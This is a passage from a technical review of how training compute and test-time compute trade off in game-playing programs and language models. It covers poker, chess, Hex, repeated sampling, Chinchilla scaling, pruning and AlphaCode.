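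Search still helped as the stored strategies grew. The best method reduced exploitability by a factor of 4 to 17 at every size in all three games. But a version without the safeguards raised exploitability from 41 to 397 in large flop hold'em with 30,000 buckets.

Matches against people support the same conclusion, but they were less controlled. Brown's 2015 program lost to four top professionals by 9.1 big blinds per hundred hands. As he explains in Lex Fridman Podcast's *Noam Brown*, it played from its stored strategy without searching, while its successor Libratus searched from halfway through each hand to the end. Libratus beat top professionals in 2017, but his team had also made other improvements by then.

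### Chess without search

In poker, search can make up for a small stored strategy. Ruoss and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, did the reverse by putting the results of search into a network's parameters. They took 10 million human games from Lichess and had the chess engine Stockfish 16 evaluate every legal move in every position, spending 50 milliseconds on each move. This produced 15.3 billion evaluations and would have taken a single copy of Stockfish about 24 years. They then trained a 270-million-parameter transformer, the type of network behind language models, to predict these evaluations. To play, the transformer scores each legal move once and picks the best, without examining replies.

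The model reached a blitz (fast chess) rating of 2,895 against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level, but only 2,299 against other programs. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that people resign lost positions that a program would play on, that the two groups' ratings may not be comparable, and that programs punish tactical mistakes more severely. The player also used some search. It tended to waste moves in won positions, so when it gave each of its top five moves more than a 99% chance of winning, it let Stockfish choose among them.

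In their own tournament, the model's rating was also 2,299. It was 412 points behind the version of Stockfish that had produced its training data, which implies an expected score of about 9% against that version, and 636 points behind Stockfish with 1.5 seconds per position. AlphaZero and Leela, each with 400 search steps, were ahead of the model by 171 and 559 points. Larger networks had higher ratings, but the gains shrank. Going from 9 million to 136 million parameters added 234 points, and doubling to 270 million added 40. Ruoss and colleagues leave open whether still larger models would close the gap.

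Some of the gap comes from the choice of network and training method. Leela's position-evaluating network, trained on self-play, reached a rating of 2,418 without further search. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), from the Leela team, notes that the DeepMind work aimed to distil a search algorithm rather than maximise playing strength. Ruoss and colleagues acknowledge that the Leela team's transformers play better at a similar size with fewer operations.

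Playing without search can also take a lot of compute. If the model processes its 79-token input afresh for each of about 30 legal moves, it uses about 1.3 trillion FLOP to choose a move. AlphaZero's network has a tenth as many parameters but applies most of them at each of the board's 64 squares, so 400 search steps use roughly the same amount of compute. AlphaZero with search, though the older program, was stronger than the model at about the same compute per move.

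### Which games support a stable rate

| Game | Training varied? | Search varied? | What the results support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hex | Yes | Yes, from 1 to 512 nodes | A stable rate below perfect play |
| Connect Four, Pentago | Yes | No | A steady training slope |
| Checkers, Oware | Network size | No | Larger networks can play worse |
| Go (AlphaGo Zero) | No | On or off | Search helps |
| Chess (AlphaZero, Leela) | No | On or off | Search helps |
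| Chess (DeepMind's transformer) | Model and data size | No | Training can store much of what a search finds |
| Poker | Three strategy sizes | On or off | Search can replace a strategy over 100 times larger |

Of these games, only Hex supports a stable exchange rate between training and test-time compute. Poker comes closest among the others because Brown and Sandholm varied both, but they only turned search on or off, so their results can't be used to estimate how playing strength changes with the amount of search. Connect Four looks like the easiest game for getting a second rate, because Neumann and Gros have released their trained players. Rating those players again with larger and smaller searches would provide the missing estimate without any new training.

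## Theories of why the trade-off is log-linear

The exchange rate between training compute and test-time compute is constant only if performance depends on them through a single product, C^a · M^b, where C is training compute, M is the compute used per answer, and a and b are constants. Lines of equal performance are then straight and parallel on logarithmic axes, and the exchange rate is a/b. A theory of the log-linear trade-off has to explain why performance depends on this product.

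Why the trade-off is log-linear also matters outside board games. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, describes the trade-off with a single slope. A slope measured in one range of compute applies to another only if some mechanism keeps it constant across both.

### Drawing random numbers

Jones compared his Hex results with a toy game, which he credits to the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. Each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of compute, and whoever holds the highest number wins. All the numbers come from the same distribution, and whatever that distribution is, each number is equally likely to be the highest. If one player draws n₁ numbers and the other draws n₂, the first wins with probability n₁ / (n₁ + n₂). Its odds of winning are therefore n₁ to n₂, the same as the ratio of compute.

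On the Elo scale, odds of ten to one correspond to a 400-point difference, so in the toy game each tenfold increase in compute adds 400 Elo. A player with twice its opponent's compute wins 67% of games. The Hex frontier rises by about 500 Elo per tenfold increase, so doubling compute there gives a win rate of about 70%.

That looks close, but the gap grows with the compute ratio. At a hundredfold advantage, the toy game gives odds of 100 to 1 and the Hex slope gives about 316 to 1. Jones also rated his players a second way, by having each play 64,000 games against a single top player. The results were noisier, and the slope was 600 Elo per OOM, further from the toy game. There is also some doubt about which slope to compare, because the toy game has only one kind of compute. With compute per move held fixed, an OOM of training adds only 300 Elo. Jones acknowledged that the resemblance might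 be luck.

His reading of it was that each player has a pool of strategies proportional to its compute, and the player that picks the better strategy wins. He did not apply this to the trade-off, but the extension is short. Let the pool have size C^a · M^b. The odds between two players are then

(C₁/C₂)^a · (M₁/M₂)^b

and the Elo rating is 400 · (a · log₁₀ C + b · log₁₀ M) plus a constant. Two players are equally strong when their pools are the same size, so the exchange rate is a/b everywhere. The Hex gains of 300 and 250 Elo correspond to a = 0.75 and b = 0.625, and a/b = 1.2.

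If a and b are free parameters, though, the model explains very little. The Elo formula already divides one player's strength by the sum of both players' strengths, so any game in which Elo rises steadily with log compute can be described as a contest between pools. Jones makes a more substantive claim, that the pool is proportional to compute. Connect Four and Pentago are evidence against this as a general law, because strength in those games grows only as training compute to the power 0.55.

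The looser version could still fail because it requires a doubling of search to add as many Elo points for a weak network as for a strong one. It also puts no upper limit on how good a random draw can be, but Hex play can't get better than perfect, so this version must fail near the top of the scale.

### Searching deeper

A second account starts from the shape of a search tree. If the program considers B moves in each position, looking d levels ahead takes about B^d nodes. The depth it reaches with M nodes is therefore log M / log B. If every extra level adds the same g Elo points, the total gain is

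g · log M / log B

which is a straight line in log M, with a slope of g / log₁₀ B per OOM of nodes or, for a given network, of FLOP.

An empty 9 × 9 Hex board has 81 possible moves. A search that tried them all would need roughly 1.9 OOM more nodes for each extra level, and Jones's largest trees, with 512 nodes, would not complete the second level. Monte Carlo tree search neglects most moves. If it effectively considers three per position (B = 3, which is a guess), each extra level takes only about 0.48 OOM more nodes, and 512 nodes reach between five and six levels. At a slope of 250 Elo per OOM, each level would then be worth about 120 Elo. The slope determines only the ratio of g to log B, so testing this account requires recording how deep the searches go and checking that Elo rises by equal steps with depth.

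Go offers far more moves per position than chess, so if each extra level of search depth improved play equally in both games, search should gain less per OOM of compute in Go. AlphaGo Zero's average gain was instead about twice that of the chess programs. But the gain per level, g, can differ between games, so this comparison doesn't settle whether the argument is correct. It shows only that the argument can't be used to predict a slope in advance.

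A little evidence comes from language models. Villalobos and Atkinson looked at data from Tree of Thoughts, a 2023 method that searches over partial chains of reasoning, and found that accuracy rose log-linearly with the number of nodes. That fits the account, although comparing accuracy with the number of nodes does not measure depth.

The weakest assumption is probably that each extra level of search adds the same gain. A search that already reaches the end of the game gains nothing from another level, and the gain may shrink well before that.

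Depth also explains only the inference half of the trade-off. A speculative explanation of the training half is that AlphaZero trains its network to reproduce the results of search, so the network stores some of the look-ahead. Suppose that storing one more level multiplies the training compute required by a fixed factor R. The total depth, stored plus searched, is then log C / log R + log M / log B, and the exchange rate is log B / log R. With B = 3, the Hex rate of 1.2 would require R to be about 2.5.

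An experimenter could check this by training networks to imitate searches of several depths and measuring the compute each one takes. DeepMind's chess transformer shows that a network can learn much of what a search finds, but the search it learned from always used the same time limit, so R can't be estimated from it.

### One position against all positions

Jones's own explanation of the near-equal exchange is that search serves one position while training has to serve them all. He did not put this into symbols, but it helps to do so. Suppose that spending x units of compute on a position improves play there by g · log x. Search spends M on the position in front of it. Training spreads C over W positions that might come up, so each gets C/W. If the two gains add, the total is

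g · log(C/W) + g · log M = g · log C + g · log M − g · log W

The number of positions W appears only in the constant, so it has no effect on the exchange rate, which is exactly 1. W can be enormous, which is why training takes so many more operations than a move. Search can therefore add few operations in absolute terms, even though it must grow by the same factor by which training compute is cut. This may be why Jones had expected a different rate.

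The explanation therefore accounts for a rate near 1, but not for the straight line, because it assumes the logarithmic gain. It also doesn't explain the difference between 1 and 1.2 unless W changes during training. If W grows as C^w, the rate becomes 1 − w, so a rate of 1.2 would need w = −0.2. A larger training run would then have fewer positions to treat separately, perhaps because better networks generalise more widely, though the Hex data don't test this.

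A cleaner test would train and evaluate players only on positions that follow from one opening. If Jones is right, the lines of equal performance should move towards lower training compute but keep the same slope.

### Sampling until one answer is right

Repeated sampling gives the most complete derivation, because it yields definite results for both training and test-time compute. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, it fails all k independent attempts with probability (1 − p)^k, or about exp(−k · p) when p is small. The failure rate on a benchmark is the average of this probability over all the problems.

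On any single problem, the probability that all k attempts fail falls exponentially with k. The average across problems falls much more slowly, because the problems still unsolved after many attempts are those with a very small chance p of success per attempt. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) shows that if the density of problems near p = 0 is proportional to p^(α−1), the average failure rate at large k is proportional to k^(−α). A smaller α means a larger share of very hard problems and a slower decline.

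That covers inference alone. To bring in training, suppose that more training compute multiplies the success probability on every problem by the same factor, C^s. Each p is then q · C^s, where q depends on the problem and not on the model, and

failure = average of exp(−k · C^s · q)

The failure rate now depends on the two budgets only through the product k · C^s, so offsetting a tenfold cut in training compute takes 10^s times as many samples. The line of equal performance is therefore straight on log-log axes. The derivation assumes nothing about how difficulty varies between problems, so the exchange rate is s whether success on the benchmark follows an S-curve, a power law or an irregular curve in log k.

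That rate counts samples. In FLOP it is s − 0.5, if compute per token grows as the square root of training compute and answers stay the same length. (The formula also breaks down once p is no longer small, since a probability cannot exceed 1. Applying the factor C^s to −ln(1 − p) instead of p removes the problem and makes the result exact.)

The prediction is that pass@k curves for weaker and stronger models, plotted against log k, should be copies of one curve shifted sideways. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) found something close to this. They drew up to 10,000 answers per problem from models in the Llama 3, Gemma and Pythia families and measured pass@k, which they call coverage. Within a family, the coverage curves had similar slopes but different horizontal positions, and their shapes were similar when shifted sideways to meet at one point.

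The overlay is good evidence for half of the argument. A shared shape makes the lines of equal performance parallel, but they are straight only if the shift is also proportional to log C, which the overlay doesn't test.

The argument also depends on a verifier that recognises every correct answer. When Brown and colleagues increased the number of samples from 100 to 10,000 on a set of maths problems, coverage by the 8-billion-parameter Llama model rose from 82.9% to 98.44%. But choosing the answer by majority vote or with a reward model (a network trained to score answers) raised the share answered correctly by less than a percentage point, from 40.50% to 41.41% at best. With these methods, extra sampling over that range could have made up for very little training compute.

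### When training helps some problems more than others

The assumption most likely to fail is the common factor C^s. More training may do little for arithmetic that a small model already handles and a great deal for problems that need several steps. Let problem i have its own exponent sᵢ. Differentiating the failure rate with respect to log C and log k, and dividing, gives

rate = Σ wᵢ · sᵢ / Σ wᵢ, where wᵢ = k · pᵢ · exp(−k · pᵢ)

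The exchange rate is a weighted average of the exponents for individual problems. The weight is largest where k · p = 1, on problems that the model solves about once in k attempts. Problems that it solves nearly every time, or has almost no chance of solving in k attempts, get almost no weight. As the budgets change, the weight shifts to different problems, which changes the rate.

For example, half of a benchmark's problems might be easier, with p = 0.1 and s = 0.5, and the other half harder, with p = 0.001 and s = 1.5, so training helps more on the harder half.

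| Share of problems solved | Samples needed | Samples needed after a tenfold cut in training | Rate, in samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 6.8 | 21.9 | 0.51 |
| 50% | 34 | 166 | 0.69 |
| 75% | 693 | 21,900 | 1.50 |

The rate triples from the first row of the table to the last, on one benchmark with one family of models. The 50% line also bends, with a rate of 0.78 for the tenfold cut before the one in the table and 0.64 for the tenfold cut after it. The rate rises with the share of problems solved, whereas it would fall if training helped the easier problems more.

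Levi (2026), in *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail*, solved a model in which unequal gains arise from the training itself. A linear predictor learns from N examples whose targets are noisy, and the amount of noise varies from one input to the next. At test time an attempt succeeds if a fresh draw of the target lands close enough to the prediction. Levi shows that this reversal of the usual arrangement, in which the model's answers vary and the target is fixed, does not change the exponents. For large k,

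failure ≈ P · k^(−β) + P_N · k^(−γ)

where β depends only on how many inputs are intrinsically noisy, and γ is inversely proportional to the predictor's remaining error. The term with the smaller exponent dominates. Early in training that is γ, because a predictor that is still wrong about the average target makes many ordinary inputs look hard. With more training γ rises until it passes β, and from then on the decline in failure gets no steeper.

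The equal-performance lines of this model are far from straight. When examples greatly outnumber parameters, the error falls as 1/N, so γ is proportional to N. Ignoring the slowly changing P_N, equal performance in the early phase means that N · log k is constant. Halving the training data then squares the number of attempts needed, from 10 to 100, and a second halving raises it to 10,000. The marginal rate is the natural logarithm of k, which is 2.3 at 10 attempts and 6.9 at 1,000. In the late phase, the dominant term does not contain N, and the rate falls towards zero. Levi concludes that a developer should favour training until the exponent stops rising, then favour more attempts.

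Levi's experiments show the predicted pattern. In one, a small language model was trained on a larger model's solutions to between 10 and 6,309 school maths problems. The failure rate fell more steeply with k as the training set grew, up to a plateau.

But a pure sideways shift produces the same pattern. If the true law were failure = (1 + k · C^s)^(−0.5), failure would depend only on the product k · C^s, and the exchange rate would be exactly constant. The curve's local slope on logarithmic axes would be 0.05 where k · C^s is 0.1, 0.25 where it is 1, and 0.45 where it is 10, and would level off at 0.5. Levi measured the slope over a fixed range of k. Over such a range, the slope would rise and then level off as C increased, even though increasing C only moves the curve sideways.

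The same caution applies to a larger study of language models. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, trained models of up to 17 billion parameters at Apple and measured pass@k on programming problems. They found that the negative log of the pass rate Q fell as a power of k, and that the power was steeper for models with more training compute. Their formula is

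log(−log Q) = log A + α · log C + β · log k + δ · log C · log k

where α, β and δ are fitted constants. Setting the change in Q to zero gives an exchange rate of

(α + δ · log k) / (β + δ · log C)

Without the last term of the formula, the rate would be α/β everywhere. Because the slope gets steeper with training, δ is negative. The rate therefore rises as samples replace training, so each further cut in training is harder to make up.

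Krajewski and colleagues fitted the formula to the smaller training budgets with up to 32 samples and predicted the remaining pass rates with an average error of about 3 percentage points. The fit is respectable, but some of the steepening would appear whatever the mechanism. Weak models have to look flatter because the pass rate, Q, can at most double when the number of samples, k, doubles. This caps the slope on their axes at about 0.22 when Q is 1%, and at 1 when Q is 37%.

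The fair comparison is between slopes at equal pass rates, not at equal k, and the overlay by Brown and colleagues comes closer to making it. Present evidence supports a common shift within a model family as a reasonable first approximation, but doesn't justify much confidence in extending it from 32 samples to 10,000.

### Budgets whose gains add

Scaling laws for language models often give each resource its own term in the loss. With one term for training and one for sampling, the loss is

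L = E + A · C^(−α) + G · k^(−γ)

where E is the loss that no amount of compute removes. The train-to-test law in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* has this additive form, with separate training terms for parameters and data.

To find the exchange rate, hold L constant while both budgets change slightly. A small fall in ln C raises the training term by αA · C^(−α) per unit, and a small rise in ln k lowers the sampling term by γG · k^(−γ) per unit. These have to cancel, so the marginal rate is

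αA · C^(−α) / (γG · k^(−γ))

Each cut in training makes the top of this fraction larger. The extra samples that compensate for it make the bottom smaller. The rate therefore rises on both counts, and the line of equal performance can't be straight. The table follows one such line for α = 0.1 and γ = 0.2, starting from a point where both terms equal 1:

| Training compute cut by | Training term | Sampling term | Samples added in total | Marginal rate |
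|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 OOM | 1.26 | 0.74 | 0.65 OOM | 0.85 |
| 2 OOM | 1.58 | 0.42 | 1.9 OOM | 1.9 |
| 3 OOM | 2.00 | 0.005 | 11.6 OOM | 210 |

Extra samples cannot make up for a 4 OOM cut in training compute, because the training term alone would exceed the original total of 2. Villalobos and Atkinson limit the marginal rate to 6, which ends the span after a cut of about 2.7 OOM in training compute and an increase of about 4.1 OOM in samples.

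Such a curve could look like a straight line for two reasons. First, the rate only moves from 0.5 to 0.85 over the first OOM, and noisy data might not show the bend. Second, if a developer raises both budgets so that the two terms shrink in proportion, the marginal rate stays the same at every level of performance, because it depends only on the ratio of the terms. Measurements taken near the balanced point of successive systems could therefore agree with each other and still not show what the rate would be for a large cut in training.

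The additive form and the product k · C^s can't both be right for repeated sampling. If the model has some chance of solving every problem, enough samples will solve them all, and the negative log of pass@k will go to zero regardless of training compute. The additive formula instead keeps it above E + A · C^(−α). That formula can hold at best over a limited range of k, or on benchmarks that include problems the model has no chance of solving.

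The two laws are easiest to tell apart at large k. Under the product law with a power-law tail, ten times the training compute removes the same fraction of the remaining failures at 1,000 samples as at 10,000. Under the additive law, training accounts for a larger share of the reducible loss as k grows, so the fraction of failures removed rises.

*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) suggests that pretraining loss may follow a power law for the same kind of reason as repeated sampling, because it is a sum of many parts that decline at different rates. A shared explanation would not determine whether the power laws for training and test-time compute multiply or add.

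Nor is multiplying enough by itself. Halder and Pehlevan (2025), in *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge*, solved a model in which a linear predictor learns from n examples, produces k random guesses, and a judge picks one. With a perfect judge, the chosen guess is the closest to the truth. The distance to the nearest of k random points shrinks as 1/k, so the squared error shrinks as 1/k². With ample data, the error is this factor multiplied by another that depends on n, but the second factor is not a power law. Dividing the two sensitivities that Halder and Pehlevan derive gives an exchange rate, in samples per training example, of

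X / (1 − 2X)

where X is proportional to the noise variance and to 1/n². If X is 0.1, the rate is 0.125. With ten times as much data, X is 0.001 and so is the rate, because the predictor has almost nothing left to learn while better guesses still help. Noisier tasks have a larger X, so inference loses some of its advantage on them.

These figures depend on the judge. When its standard differs enough from the truth, the error first falls as the number of samples k grows, then rises, because a larger pool gives the judge more chances to pick a wrong answer. Halder and Pehlevan found the same pattern when one language model judged another's answers to school maths problems. Once the error starts to rise, more samples can't replace any training.

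## Estimates fitted to published scaling curves

In 2023 Villalobos and Atkinson estimated exchange rates for several techniques without training any language models. They looked for techniques for which other researchers had published enough data to show how performance varies with both training and inference compute. Besides game search, which they studied in Hex, they found three: training a smaller model on more data, pruning, and repeated sampling.

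For each technique, they fitted a formula, drew its lines of equal performance, and measured the span over which the marginal rate stayed within their 6-to-1 limit. This limit rules out adding more than 6 OOM of inference compute to save 1 OOM of training compute, or the reverse.

### A smaller model trained on more data

A developer can reach a given loss (the model's error in predicting text) with a large model and less data, or with a small model and more data. The small model is cheaper to run. Villalobos and Atkinson took this trade-off from the "Chinchilla" scaling law, which Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2022:

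L = E + A · N^(−α) + B · D^(−β)

N is again the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens, and E the loss that no amount of compute can remove. Substituting N = I/2 and D = C/(3I), where I is inference compute per token and C is training compute, gives an iso-performance curve for each value of the loss. Along the curve, about 1.2 OOM of extra training compute saves about 0.7 OOM of inference compute. In the direction this report uses, the rate is about 0.6 OOM of inference compute per OOM of training compute.

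The average hides a very uneven curve. Differentiating the formula gives a marginal rate of 1/(r − 1), where r is α times the parameter term divided by β times the data term. At the Chinchilla-optimal point, which reaches the loss with the least training compute, r is 1 and the rate is infinite. As the model shrinks, r grows and the rate falls towards zero. The table starts from the optimal model and uses the exponents Hoffmann and colleagues fitted, 0.34 for α and 0.28 for β:

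| Inference saved | Extra training needed | Tokens per parameter, relative to optimal | Marginal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 OOM | 0.03 OOM | 3 times | 2.8 |
| 0.4 OOM | 0.16 OOM | 9 times | 1.0 |
| 0.6 OOM | 0.46 OOM | 45 times | 0.5 |
| 0.8 OOM | 1.2 OOM | 570 times | 0.2 |
| 1.0 OOM | 4.9 OOM | 8 million times | close to 0 |

The first savings in inference compute take very little extra training compute, but further savings take increasingly more. Villalobos and Atkinson give the example of a model that saves 1 OOM of inference for 2 OOM of training. With these exponents, 2 OOM of training saves 0.9 OOM of inference, and saving the remaining 0.1 OOM takes almost 3 OOM more training. A model smaller than about a tenth of the optimal size can't reach the same loss with any amount of data. The loss level cancels out of the calculation, which explains why they found the same span at every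 scale.

This trade can save training compute for an "overtrained" model, one trained on more data per parameter than the optimum, but not for a model already at the optimum. Villalobos and Atkinson assumed that most models at the time used close to the minimum training compute, but *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* notes that developers now deliberately overtrain the smaller models in a family.

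Later experiments support the curve at lower ratios of tokens to parameters. Krajewski and colleagues trained models with up to 160 tokens per parameter, eight times the usual optimum of 20. They fitted a formula of the same form, without the floor E, to the logarithm of benchmark accuracy. It predicted the accuracy of held-out runs, including all those at 160 tokens per parameter, with an average error of about 1.8 percentage points. These experiments cover roughly the first two rows of the table, whereas the 1.2-for-0.7 estimate relies on ratios several hundred times the optimum.

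### Pruning

Pruning removes parameters from a network that has already been trained. The data here came from image classifiers and a method called iterative magnitude pruning. The developer trains the network, sets the smallest weights to zero, resets the others to their starting values, trains again, and repeats. If each round removes a fraction x of the remaining weights, n rounds multiply training compute by

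(1 − (1 − x)^n) / x

because each round trains a smaller network than the last. Removing 20% at a time, about ten rounds leave a tenth of the weights and cost 4.5 times the original training compute.

The largest classifiers kept their performance at that size, so about 0.7 OOM of extra training compute saved 1 OOM of inference compute, a rate of about 1.4. Smaller classifiers could not be pruned as much without losing performance. Villalobos and Atkinson suspected that the large ones were overfitting and had more weights than they needed, and they did not expect the same improvement with scale in generative models or on harder tasks. They also assumed that zeroed weights require no compute, so pruning saves nothing on a chip that multiplies by zero as it would by any other number.

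If each round removes 20% of the remaining weights, the training factor can never exceed 5. The number of weights a network can lose limits this trade, and results from image classifiers are weak evidence of that number for a language model.

### Sampling programs from AlphaCode

Repeated sampling gave by far the largest estimate. The data came from *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022), which describes a DeepMind system for solving programming-contest problems. AlphaCode came in five sizes, from 284 million to 41 billion parameters, and generated up to a million programs per problem. The share of problems solved rose roughly linearly with the log of the number of samples, and faster for larger models.

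Villalobos and Atkinson explained this with a notion of "exploration". More samples explore more possible solutions, and a model with more training explores more with each sample. They wrote accuracy P as an S-curve whose slope b depends on training compute:

b = a · log C + c

P = b · [s₀(log I − x₀) − s₁(log I − x₀ − 1/b)]

Here a, c and x₀ are fitted constants. Each s is a smoothed version of a function that equals zero for negative inputs and the input itself for positive ones. Without the smoothing, accuracy would stay at zero until log I reached x₀, rise by b for each OOM of inference, and stop at exactly 100%.

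On the rising part, reaching accuracy P takes P/b orders of magnitude beyond x₀. Since b is linear in log C, the iso-performance curve is a hyperbola, with a marginal rate of a · P / b². An invented example, in which each OOM of training adds 2 percentage points to the slope, shows how it behaves:

| Training cut by | Slope per OOM of inference | Inference beyond x₀ for 20% accuracy | For 40% accuracy |
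|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 points | 2.0 OOM | 4.0 OOM |
| 1 OOM | 8 points | 2.5 OOM | 5.0 OOM |
| 2 OOM | 6 points | 3.3 OOM | 6.7 OOM |
| 3 OOM | 4 points | 5.0 OOM | 10.0 OOM |

Each further cut in training compute requires more additional test-time compute than the one before. The part of the hyperbola within the 6-to-1 limits also gets longer as accuracy rises, in proportion to the square root of P.

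For pass@k, in the fitted model, 3 to 4 orders of magnitude (OOM) more inference compute can replace up to 2 OOM of training compute at low accuracy, and 6 OOM can replace 4 when accuracy is nearly perfect. Villalobos and Atkinson's summary table lists 6 OOM of inference for 3 of training, and their list of main findings gives 5 to 6 OOM of inference for 3 to 4 of training. These figures imply 1.25 to 2 OOM of inference per OOM of training, so a tenfold cut in training compute would require 18 to 100 times as much inference compute.

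### Why ten submissions change the result

The same programs look much less valuable under 10@k, where AlphaCode may submit only ten of its k samples. Villalobos and Atkinson estimated that the tradeoff under this metric spans 1 order of magnitude of training compute for 1.45 orders of magnitude of inference compute.

Verification makes the difference. With pass@k, one correct program in a million is enough, because the hidden tests will recognise it. With 10@k, the system has to choose its submissions using the few example tests printed in the problem. Those remove about 99% of samples but can leave tens of thousands. If a fraction f of the survivors are correct and the system submits ten at random, its chance of success is

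1 − (1 − f)^10

Once there are plenty of survivors, this chance no longer depends on k. At f = 1% it is just under 10%, whether the system draws ten thousand samples or a million. Training or a better filter can raise f. DeepMind grouped the surviving programs by their behaviour and submitted one from each of the largest groups, because correct programs tend to behave alike. That raised the 41-billion-parameter model's solve rate at a million samples from 31.8% to 34.2%, still well below what perfect selection would achieve.

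In the fitted formula for 10@k, the S-curve therefore stops at a fixed point x₁, and its final height is b · (x₁ − x₀). Suppose that in the invented example the curve stops 5 orders of magnitude beyond x₀. After one tenfold cut in training compute, the most the model can reach is 40%. After a second tenfold cut, its ceiling is 30%, so no number of samples will get it to 40%.

AlphaCode's published solve rates allow a rough check on the 1.45. With a million samples, the 1.1-billion-parameter model solved 24.2% of the validation problems under 10@k. By interpolation, the 8.7-billion-parameter model, which had about 17 times the training compute, needed about 23,000 samples to match that. So 1.6 OOM of samples replaced 1.2 OOM of training compute, a rate of 1.3 OOM of samples per OOM of training. But each sample from the smaller model takes about an eighth as much compute, so the rate is only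 0.6 when counted in FLOP. The same comparison starting from 10,000 samples gives 0.8 in samples and almost zero in FLOP. The 1.45 is about the right size if one counts samples, but a single number describes these data poorly.

The two largest models show no trade-off between training compute and test-time compute. The 8.7-billion-parameter model reached 30.1% with a million samples, and the 41-billion-parameter model used more of both kinds of compute to match it. This is probably because DeepMind stopped training the larger model early. The early stop also means that one of the five points used in the fit is off the trend.

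### The Minerva results

Villalobos and Atkinson themselves had doubts about the 6 OOM span because of results on mathematics problems. Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022) introduced Google's Minerva models in *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* and sampled up to 256 answers per problem. When Villalobos and Atkinson plotted these results, pass@k seemed to level off much as n@k did. If pass@k has a ceiling that depends on training, sampling can't make up for a large cut in training compute, even with a perfect verifier. They accepted that pass@k on code might also level off with enough samples, which would invalidate their pass@k model.

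Lewkowycz and colleagues interpret their data differently. On the MATH dataset of competition problems, choosing the most common answer reached 97% of its eventual accuracy by 64 samples. Pass@k kept improving because it counts a problem as solved if any sample is correct, even when the correct answer is too rare to win a vote. For the 62-billion-parameter model, pass@k had reached 84.5% by 256 samples, and it must flatten as it approaches 100%.

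Later evidence supports their reading. In 2024, Brown and colleagues tested a small model, Pythia-160M, on a subset of MATH. Its pass@k rose from 0.27% with one sample to 57% with 10,000.

Some of that growth is luck, though, because a checker that tests only the final answer will accept a right number reached by wrong reasoning, and more samples make this more likely. Lewkowycz and colleagues inspected problems that the 62-billion-parameter model had failed by majority vote but passed because of a single correct answer. They judged about 30% of these to be false positives and estimated that the true pass@256 was above 68%. Code has the same weakness when its tests are inadequate. DeepMind reduced false positives from 62% to 4% by adding generated tests and filtering its problems.

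The rising slope is now the bigger problem for the 6 OOM span. If the pass@k curves of one model family only shift sideways, as the overlay by Brown and colleagues suggests, nothing makes the span grow as it does under the hyperbola. AlphaCode's lines could be steeper for larger models because the models all sit on the lower part of one shared S-curve, which gets steeper as models get stronger. The steeper slopes that Krajewski and colleagues and Levi found may have the same cause. In Levi's model the slope eventually levels off, whereas b in the fitted formula rises without limit.

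### Three shapes of trade-off

From these cases and Hex, Villalobos and Atkinson drew three general shapes:

- **Constant span.** The range of the exchange stays the same as performance improves. This is the Chinchilla case, and they expected it wherever models are far from perfect performance. A constant-elasticity function, which economists use for two inputs that partly replace each other, describes it well.
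- **Shrinking span.** The range narrows as performance nears its ceiling, as it does in Hex.
- **Growing span.** Adding either kind of compute always helps, and the range widens. The only plausible example they had was pass@k on code.

They put 10@k in the shrinking group, although their fit showed no change with scale. They had little confidence in that fit because the data covered few orders of magnitude. The growing group is also uncertain, since they expected code to saturate eventually. The span would then stay constant for most of a task's history and close as systems master the task.

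Combining techniques could extend the range, but Villalobos and Atkinson thought that Hex, where the spans nearly added up, was a special case. Overtraining and pruning both shrink the model, so using one reduces the gain from the other. The same applies to tree search and repeated sampling, which both run the network more often. Overtraining and search use different mechanisms, so they should combine well. Villalobos and Atkinson put the practical limit at 2 to 3 OOM of savings, or 6 OOM or more where solutions are easy to verify.

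*Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* has since tested one such pair, overtraining and repeated sampling, in language models. Roberts and colleagues fitted their scaling law to 106 models, then trained new, heavily overtrained ones where the law predicted the best results. At equal inference budgets, with smaller models drawing more samples, the overtrained models consistently beat Chinchilla-optimal ones, and they still did after fine-tuning. This is good evidence that the two techniques work together, but it doesn't show whether their spans add up. Every model also had fewer than a billion parameters and was tested on simple tasks.

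### The estimates side by side

The table lists every estimate in the same direction. For the first two rows, this means starting from the overtrained or pruned model and removing the extra training.

| Technique | Source of data | Training compute cut | Inference compute added | Rate | Span as scale grows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less data, larger model | Chinchilla scaling law | 1.2 OOM | 0.7 OOM | 0.6 | Constant |
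| Less pruning | Image classifiers | 0.7 to 1 OOM | 1 OOM | 1 to 1.4 | Grows slightly |
| Sampling, pass@k | AlphaCode | 2 to 4 OOM | 3 to 6 OOM | 1.25 to 2 | Grows |
| Sampling, 10@k | AlphaCode | 1 OOM | 1.45 OOM | 1.45 | Constant |

The first row has the best evidence, because the Chinchilla law was fitted to many training runs and later work has tested part of the range. The pass@k row has the weakest evidence. Villalobos and Atkinson acknowledge that they extrapolated over twice the range they had fitted, and AlphaCode's five models cover about 2.6 OOM of training compute, so no pair of them could show a trade of 4 OOM.

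Brown and colleagues found that gains from sampling continue over many samples with a reliable verifier but stop early without one. This supports the contrast between the two sampling rows, but they did not remeasure either exchange rate.

All the language data also date from 2022 or earlier, before developers trained models to reason at length, but the estimates are still used. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* builds on the rule of thumb that each technique saves about 1 OOM of one kind of compute in exchange for somewhat more than 1 OOM of the other. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* compares the estimates with reasoning models' scores on GPQA, a set of hard science questions. *When does a scaling result justify a different allocation?* (2026) cautions that the result of a later comparison of model sizes depends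 on the tasks, models, scoring and method of counting FLOP, and is "not a conversion factor". The same caution applies to these estimates.

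## Language-model experiments with matched compute budgets

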